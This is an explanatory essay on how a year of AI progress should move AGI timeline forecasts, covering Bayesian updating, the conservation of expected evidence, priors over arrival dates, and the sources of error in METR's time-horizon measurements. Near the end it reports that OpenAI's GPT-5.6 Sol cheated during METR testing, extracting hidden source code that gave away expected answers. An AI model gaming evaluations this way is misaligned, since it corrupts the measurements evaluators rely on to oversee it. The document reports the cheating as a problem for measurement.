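# How much a single year of AI progress should move a timeline forecast

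## What a timeline forecast is and what a year can change in it

An AI timeline forecast states when AI is likely to reach some defined level of ability. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes such forecasts, put even odds on a "Superhuman AI Researcher" arriving before 2029. He was the most bullish member of his team. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that by 10 November the whole team expected one during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. How can we tell whether a change like that is the right size?

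### Median and mode

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution. It spreads 100% of probability over all the dates on which the milestone could arrive, with some left over for "never". Here is an invented one:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| 2031 | 9% | 66% |
| 2032 | 7% | 73% |
| 2033–2036 | 12% | 85% |
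| 2037–2046 | 8% | 93% |
| Later or never | 7% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls about five months into 2030. The median is later because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could take decades, which gives the distribution a long right-hand tail. Someone who holds this forecast can consistently say that 2028 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not have arrived by the end of 2028. The forecast has no average date because it includes some chance that the milestone never arrives, which is one reason forecasters usually quote medians.

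Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can make an unchanged forecast look revised, or make a real revision look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project's best-known work is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team members saw 2027 as close to their modal year. Their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to correct this error. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years,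 to December 2030, and measuring from the mode instead makes the change look a year longer.

### Why the milestone needs a definition

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap makes sense, because employers have to adopt the machines after engineers build them. But different framings of the same definition can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

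Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. A year of evidence about what AI can do bears much more directly on the computer scientist's date than on the economist's.

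The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what AI can do inside a leading AI company. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that codes well enough that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that does research well enough that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

Forecasts can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government halting AI training for a year would be no reason to change that kind of forecast, but a forecast of what will actually happen would have to move to a later date.

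### The terms for a year's progress

Forecasters measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so forecasters prefer scales with more room for growth.

One such scale is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can run on its own, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is also not a sharp cutoff between tasks an AI can and can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*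 gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 put the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Differences within that interval compound over a year. The horizon grows about sevenfold in a year if it doubles every 129 days, about fivefold at 158 days, and about elevenfold at 104 days.

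A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the ECI's current level at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year.

That yearly rise is the pace of progress on a chosen measure. A claim that the pace has changed needs a baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main evidence behind the November revision, put progress at Anthropic at roughly twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, and that the plausible range for the increase is about 1.3 to 3 times.

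Noise is variation in measured progress that doesn't help predict the future pace. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, the figures changed somewhat, mostly within the old margins of error, although the models were the same. Separately, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. At a doubling time of 129 days, that correction removed about five weeks of apparent progress.

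A regime change is a lasting change in the underlying pace. The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused one. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including the ECI and the time horizon.

### Distance and pace

The arrival date can be written as a sum:

**arrival date = today + remaining distance / future pace**

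The distance is how far the best current AI is from the milestone, on some scale. The pace is the average rate of progress over that distance. It may differ from last year's pace if, for instance, growth in computing power or research staff slows, or AI speeds up its own development.

Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 show how the calculation works. They use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He put it at 2x and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. He expected the uplift minus one to grow exponentially, since an uplift of 1x means no help. That quantity had to rise from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, this takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

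Other values for the same inputs, all of which the AI Futures Project discusses, change the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Doublings left | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 |
| Uplift is already 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |

The largest spread comes from uncertainty about how much AI helps today. The 4x is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff, who may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04x is the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. A better measurement of today's uplift could move this forecast by a year or more, even without unusual progress in AI.

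The calculation also helps explain the long right-hand tail. If the milestone is 60 index points away, it is four years off at 15 points a year. It would arrive one year sooner at 20 points a year, but two years later at 10.

A year's evidence can change four things in a forecast: the distance left to the milestone, the estimated pace of progress, the belief about where the milestone lies on the scale, and whether the milestone has been reached.

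Distance and pace are easy to confuse, and the same one-year gain can justify different revisions depending on how it affects each. Suppose the index has the same 60 points to go and is expected to rise by 15 a year, but rises by 30 in the next year. If the extra 15 points are measurement error, the true distance is 45 points, which will take three more years, so the arrival date doesn't change. If the extra points are real but came from a one-off jump, the remaining 30 points will take two years at the old pace, and the date moves one year earlier. If the pace has doubled for good, those 30 points will take only one more year, and the date moves two years earlier.

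It is harder to learn where the milestone lies. Lifland said on AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about the capability that an automated coder needs. The required time horizon may not even be finite, because an AI that beat the best people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its horizon. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, above which METR considers its own measurements unreliable, and doubles every 129 days, it would reach one working month in about 14 months and a hundred working years in nearly five years. Another year of data on the trend would make the estimate of the doubling time more precise but leave most of the disagreement about the required capability in place.

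Two people can therefore watch the same year and reasonably revise their forecasts by different amounts. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades off. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks track progress towards the milestone. Fast benchmark gains should move Erdil's forecast less, and he can expect those gains without contradicting it.

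Whether the milestone arrived matters even when every measurement comes in as expected. If it arrived, the forecast is resolved. Otherwise, the forecaster has to redistribute that year's probability among the later dates and "never".

### Bayes' rule

Evidence about pace rarely settles the matter, so the forecaster needs a way to shift probability between explanations in proportion to the evidence. Bayes' rule does this, and its simplest form uses odds:

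**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the time horizon doubles either every four months or every seven, and considers the slower pace three times as likely. The prior odds on the faster pace are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The forecaster then sees a year of results that would occur 60% of the time under the faster pace and 20% of the time under the slower one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If six doublings remain, the wait is 24 months at the faster pace and 42 at the slower. The probability-weighted average wait falls from 37.5 months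 to 33, so evidence that triples the odds on the faster pace makes the expected date four and a half months earlier.

The November revision rested on evidence that looked much stronger. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. That low probability shows that the evidence was surprising, but it is only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. The size of the update also depends on how probable the evidence was under rival hypotheses and how plausible those hypotheses were beforehand.

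The evidence was also only an estimate of the speed-up, and it could be wrong. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Outsiders have to rely mainly on METR's conclusions, so for them the likelihood ratio depends on how often METR would have reached the same conclusions if the true speed-up had been much smaller.

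## What the forecast should do if the year goes as expected

A forecaster who dates AGI by extrapolating a trend has already counted on next year's progress. If the trend implies a sevenfold rise in METR's time horizon, a sevenfold rise is no reason to bring the date forward. Only the difference between actual and expected progress should move the forecast. The first step is therefore to write down the expectation before the data arrive.

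In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasts, published figures for what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026. He checked them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that progress had been faster than they implied. Without a written record, he could easily have remembered expecting roughly what happened.

A year's progress can be faster than one forecaster expected and slower than another did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have taken the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours, but the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days. This gave someone who had extrapolated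 the old trend reason to move their dates earlier, and someone who had counted on eight hours reason to move them later.

A useful record gives the odds of each possible result and the forecast that would follow from it. Kokotajlo described a similar plan in a comment on the model the AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025. He wanted real data on how much AI was already speeding up AI research, so he could compare them with the model's prediction and adjust its parameters if the two diverged too much.

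### Conservation of expected evidence

The average of the forecasts planned for each possible result, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal today's forecast. Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

The derivation is short. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AGI arrives by 2032", and let E be a possible result, such as "the index rises by more than 20 points this year". Either E happens or it doesn't, so:

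**P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)**

The chance that H and E are both true is the chance of E times the chance of H given E. Doing the same for "not E" gives:

**P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)**

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the weighted average of the two possible posteriors.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 25% chance to the faster of two paces. A year of strong results, which had a 30% chance overall, would raise that to 50%, and a year without them would lower it to 14.3%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each kind of year, is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14.3% = 25%.

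This rules out treating every possible result as evidence for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials, where a wicked life counted as proof of guilt and so did a virtuous one, because witches were said to pretend to be good. A forecaster makes the same mistake by taking a fast year as a sign that AGI is near and a slow year as a sign that companies are hiding their best models.

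Under this rule, the direction of an update can still be predictable. The forecaster above has a 70% chance of ending the year less confident in the faster pace. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more extreme example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. This doesn't justify raising it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

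Carlsmith's main concern is people who expect AI to improve but change their minds only when they see it happen. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. That person should put the chance of catastrophe at 42% today, but they may say 10% while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, then jump to 50% when they try it. The same can happen with dates, so a forecaster who is confident that next year's models will be impressive, and suspects that using them will shorten their timeline, should shorten it now.

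The rule also limits how far anyone can expect to move. As Carlsmith points out, you should never think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that your probability will grow x-fold. Otherwise those cases alone would pull the average of your possible future probabilities above today's figure. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think there is at most a 25% chance that further evidence will raise it to 20%.

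These limits don't justify defending a bad number. In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might justify the change, but he also thinks he may have been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops" and correct the figure.

### Why an ordinary year can still move the forecast

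A year that goes as expected still gives the forecaster some information, because they weren't certain it would. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that progress continues this year and a 20% chance that it stalls. You would put AGI by 2032 at 50% if it continues and at 5% if it stalls, so your forecast today is 41%. If progress continues, your forecast should rise to 50%, because the expected year is a little better than the average of the possible outcomes, which includes a stall.

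Several ordinary years in a row can therefore move the forecast steadily in one direction. Yudkowsky has mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, answers that such a drift is poor evidence of irrationality. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to favour that candidate. If good news is twice as likely as bad, they might move to 63% after good news and 54% after bad, which averages to 60%.

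A better check is calibration, meaning whether events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Both this check and the statistical test for excessive movement in someone's beliefs require a record of many forecasts.

Lewis also warns against giving too much credit to people who seem to have been ahead of the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. Someone who said 99% for all ten will see the crowd move towards them nine times. But their forecasts still score worse than the crowd's, because the penalty for the one miss outweighs the nine small gains.

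### A year without arrival

Now suppose a forecaster learns only whether the milestone has arrived, and starts out thinking it is equally likely to arrive at any time over the next 20 years. The median is then year 10. If a year passes without arrival, 19 equally likely years remain, and the median moves six months later, to year 10.5. The median wait still falls, from 10 years to 9.5.

The chance of arrival by year 10 falls from 50% to 9/19, or 47.4%. This obeys the rule, because there was a 5% chance that the milestone would arrive in the first year and make the probability 100%:

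**0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.474 = 0.5**

*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) proves that the probability that something will happen by a deadline should never rise merely because time passes without the event. It must fall whenever the event could have happened in the meantime. How quickly it falls depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next short period if it hasn't happened yet.

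In the 20-year example, the hazard rate rises because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining years. If the rate instead stays constant at 5% a year, the median wait is 13.5 years. It is still 13.5 years after each year in which the milestone doesn't arrive, so the median date moves one year later every year.

Medians need not obey the conservation rule. With the constant 5% chance, the median has a 95% chance of moving to year 14.5, and there is a 5% chance that the milestone arrives in the first year, on average about halfway through. The average of those dates, weighted by their probabilities, is year 13.8, so this forecaster should expect the median to slip by more than three months even though the forecast is consistent. The rule holds for the mean date, if there is one, and for the probability of arrival by any fixed date. Anyone checking whether a revision is consistent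 should use those probabilities.

### Is AGI always the same number of years away?

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that the predicted date recedes as fast as time passes. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions and found that both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives a recent example. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of the following year. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of the following year. The later milestone is more demanding, so he didn't simply repeat the prediction with a new date.

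The constant 5% chance shows that a receding date isn't necessarily a mistake. A more ordinary-looking forecast can behave in much the same way. Consider again the invented forecast with a mode of 2028 and a median in 2030, and suppose the only news each year is that the milestone hasn't arrived:

| At the start of | Median date | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | End of May 2030 | 3 years 5 months |
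| 2028 | End of October 2030 | 2 years 10 months |
| 2029 | Late November 2031 | 2 years 11 months |
| 2030 | Early December 2032 | 2 years 11 months |

For three years in a row, the forecast put the milestone just under three years away. The forecaster only removed the years that had passed and rescaled the probabilities for the rest, without changing their mind.

The force of the complaint depends on how short the predicted wait was and how often the forecast failed. At 5% a year, there is a 60% chance of ten years without arrival, so ten such years are little evidence against the forecast. Someone whose median stayed at 20 years for half a century would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no arrival in that time. Failures are harder to excuse when the predicted wait is very short. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's article from March 2025, complained that Musk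 had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. If each promise had had an even chance of coming true, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

The complaint is also stronger against forecasts that rest on a trend. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend and expects AGI in four years should, after a year of progress on that trend, expect it in three. If they still say four, they must have changed an assumption, such as the level that AGI requires or the pace they expect later, and they should be able to say which.

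Forecasts haven't kept AGI at a constant distance. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020. As of February 2026 it was 2033, about seven years away, even after moving two years later over the previous year. A year without AGI can only push the date later, so the large move earlier must have come from other evidence or a change of mind.

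### How much a year of failure counts

A forecaster who uses a constant 5% chance assumes that the rate is known. In practice the rate is uncertain, and each year without AGI is some evidence that it is low. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out how strong that evidence is. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

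Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is equally plausible at the outset, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the trials began. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years.

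The trouble is the starting point. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore let the chance on the first trial be 1/N, with N chosen by looking at how long comparable scientific and technological projects took. After n failures, the chance on the next trial becomes:

**1 / (N + n/v)**

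Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson preferred a v of about 1 and an N between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300.

Under the formula, each further year without AGI matters less. With Laplace's rule, the first failure cuts the yearly chance by a third, from 1/2 to 1/3, while the 65th cuts it by only 1.5%, from 1/66 to 1/67. Failures matter even less to someone who started with a low yearly chance. With N at 300, all 64 years of failure lower the chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and one more year lowers it by less than 0.3%.

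Even a small fall in the yearly chance affects the median. Three forecasts that learn only about arrival show how differently the wait can change:

| Forecast | Median wait now | After 1 year without arrival | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely over 20 years | 10 years | 9.5 years | 5 years |
| Constant 5% a year | 13.5 years | 13.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Laplace's rule after 64 failures | 65 years | 66 years | 75 years |

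Under Laplace's rule, each year that passes without AGI moves the median date two years later. The date moves one year because time has passed, and another because a year without success makes it more likely that AGI is hard.

Besides calendar years, Davidson counted trials as percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers and in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Because both were growing quickly, a recent year contained more trials than an early one. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if trials were calendar years, 8% if they were increases in researchers' work, and 15% if they were increases in computing power. He combined these estimates, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

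Davidson's estimate was a starting point to update with other evidence. His method excludes information about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, which he acknowledged may be the most important evidence. A forecaster in 2026 who has years of measurements of AI's abilities should give them far more weight than the fact that another year passed without AGI.

### Should a year of data narrow the forecast?

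A reader of the AI Futures Project's post about its new model asked whether the uncertainty about the date of an Automated Coder should shrink once the 2026 data were in. Lifland replied that it should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily grow. He said the team would probably become slightly more confident if timelines looked shorter or stayed about the same, but might become less confident if they looked longer.

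The first half of that answer follows from the law of total variance, which is related to the conservation rule. Variance measures how widely a forecast's dates are spread. If it is finite, today's variance equals the average variance after the evidence plus the variance of the possible new mean dates. The variance therefore can't rise on average, though it can rise after a particular result. With the constant 5% chance, a year without arrival leaves the spread unchanged, so all the average narrowing comes from the 5% chance that the milestone arrives and its date becomes known.

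A slow year can widen the forecast because the same uncertainty about distance covers more years at a slower pace. Suppose the milestone is between 45 and 60 index points away. At 15 points a year, reaching it will take three to four years. If a slow year persuades the forecaster to expect only 7.5 points a year, it will take six to eight. The range doubles from one year to two, although the forecaster knows just as much about the distance. Lifland added that computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly further into the future. Each additional step towards the milestone then takes longer, which pushes the later dates back even more.

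### Startling events

Much of what people notice in a year of AI progress is a few startling events, such as the release of a surprisingly capable model. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, argues that such events should usually change our beliefs very little. For example, a sensible person already expects terrorist attacks at some rate, including an enormous one every few decades. When an enormous one happens, they should check that it fits the rate they expected and, if it does, carry on as before.

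His calculation uses pandemics caused by laboratory leaks. Someone might think the chance of one is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade, for an average of about 21%. Their estimate for the next decade should rise to 27.5% if a leak causes a pandemic this decade, and fall to about 20% if none does. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so even a pandemic caused by a leak should barely affect the decision.

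Alexander also gives an example of people learning too much from single cases. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, critics told the effective altruism movement that companies need strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, people concluded that strong boards are dangerous. A forecaster who moves their AGI date two years closer after every impressive release, and two years further away after every disappointing one, will swing back and forth in the same way. Someone who already expected about one startling release a year has little reason to change their forecast after this year's.

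But the argument only works for someone who already had a sound distribution over such events. Alexander accepts that a large update is right when an event exposes a flaw in someone's model, or when they had thought it nearly impossible. These exceptions matter a great deal for AI because forecasters have only a few years of data on measures such as the time horizon, whereas Alexander has a list of over a hundred mass shootings to consult and so can ignore one more.

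The small update in his example also depends on the two theories predicting fairly similar rates. If the lower rate had been 1% per decade instead of 10%, a leak would have raised the estimate from 17% to 32%. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, also replied that many people had no model of laboratory leaks, or assumed that scientists would be too careful to let one happen. A massive update would be reasonable for them.

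Writing down expectations in advance helps a forecaster tell whether the year's result was a surprise. If they gave it a 30% chance, they can treat it as one of the outcomes they had planned for. If they gave it 1%, or never considered it, they have to weigh rival explanations for it.

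## Measuring how far AI advanced in a year

A forecaster who has written down how much progress to expect in a year needs a measurement to compare with that prediction, along with its margin of error. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can both provide a measurement, but the estimate for a single AI model can be off by several months' worth of progress.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

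*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR's version 1.1 of the measure, from January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

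The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff review suspicious attempts for cheating.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time the task takes a person, t:

**p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is 1/2 when t equals h. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit the passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

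Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes the slope β about 0.6. On this curve, its predicted success rate is 98% on one-minute tasks and still 37% on 30-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the results change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded five percentage points more often on tasks near its horizon, and the slope had stayed the same, its horizon would have been about 40% longer, or half a doubling.

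### How wrong one estimate can be

METR first put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about 3.5 doublings, which is 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

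Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the original. It put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new interval spans 2.1 doublings, or a little over eight months of progress.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons, so it reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include and on luck in the runs.

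The interval leaves out other errors. In a 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. A task is more likely to end up among the longest if someone overestimated its length. The long tasks are therefore probably shorter on average than METR's figures, which makes the best models look better than they are.

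Barry also tried several other reasonable ways to analyse the data. They had their largest effects on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths (rough estimate) | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |

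In the second row, the horizon gets shorter even though the model's results improve. A strong model occasionally fails a very easy task, and the formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the failures lets the curve fall more steeply. All the changes shorten the horizon, and most affect older models less, so METR's recent horizons are more likely to be too long than too short. Barry found that reasonable choices generally give horizons within the published intervals, but this is partly because the intervals are so wide.

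### Comparing two models

Measuring a year's gain means comparing two estimates, and some errors affect both. For example, METR estimates how long a task takes humans by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Using the arithmetic mean would make the tasks about 25% longer on average. If that lengthened every model's horizon by 25%, the percentage growth from one year to the next would stay the same.

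Errors from the choice of tasks partly cancel when AI models are compared, because the models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. An unusually easy set therefore raises the measured horizons of all of them. Kwa says this makes the error in a comparison between models "a bit smaller". Suppose each horizon could be off by a factor of two (one doubling) in either direction, and the true gain over the year is eightfold (three doublings). If the two errors were independent, the error in the gain would be √2, or about 1.4, doublings, and the measured gain could plausibly be anywhere from threefold to 21-fold. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would narrow to between fourfold and 16-fold.

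METR's change of tasks shows that the effect of task choice doesn't fully cancel when the same two models are compared. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a gain of 5.7 doublings. On the version 1.1 tasks, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, a gain of 6.5 doublings. The difference equals about three months of progress. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

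These errors matter much less over several years. An error of 1.4 doublings is nearly half of the progress in a three-doubling year, but only about 15% of the progress in three such years. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable, but the two models' intervals overlap substantially. The overlap exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it doesn't account for errors the two models share, but the data are still too noisy to show a trend over a single year.

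### Equal multiples are not always equal progress

Counting doublings treats a rise from 3 minutes to 30 as the same amount of progress as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from which AIs succeeded at it, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes people. METR's formula requires difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time, so they instead used a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

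The new curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so an AI that can do the 2-minute tasks needs little improvement to do the 30-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve was also better than a straight line at predicting results it had not been fitted to. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, while the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest AIs.

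METR's published series is still useful as a measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line seems to measure ability on these tasks well, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes. A forecaster can use the doublings as units of progress, but taking the minutes literally is risky, especially when extrapolating to milestones. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way for tasks longer than 30 hours.

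They also found that rerunning an AI on the same task provides less information than it might seem to. All of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. More runs therefore do little to reduce the error, and METR needs more tasks, particularly long ones.

### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for their results to distinguish them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even the larger version 1.1 set as "nearly saturated". The version 1.1 chart ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more, which is beyond the range METR can measure reliably with these tasks.

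Saturation widens the error because failures on long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and where it crosses depends on a few tasks and the curve's assumed shape.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The trade publication R&D World reported that the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them removed the data for several long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.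 That interval covers almost ten doublings, or more than three years of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

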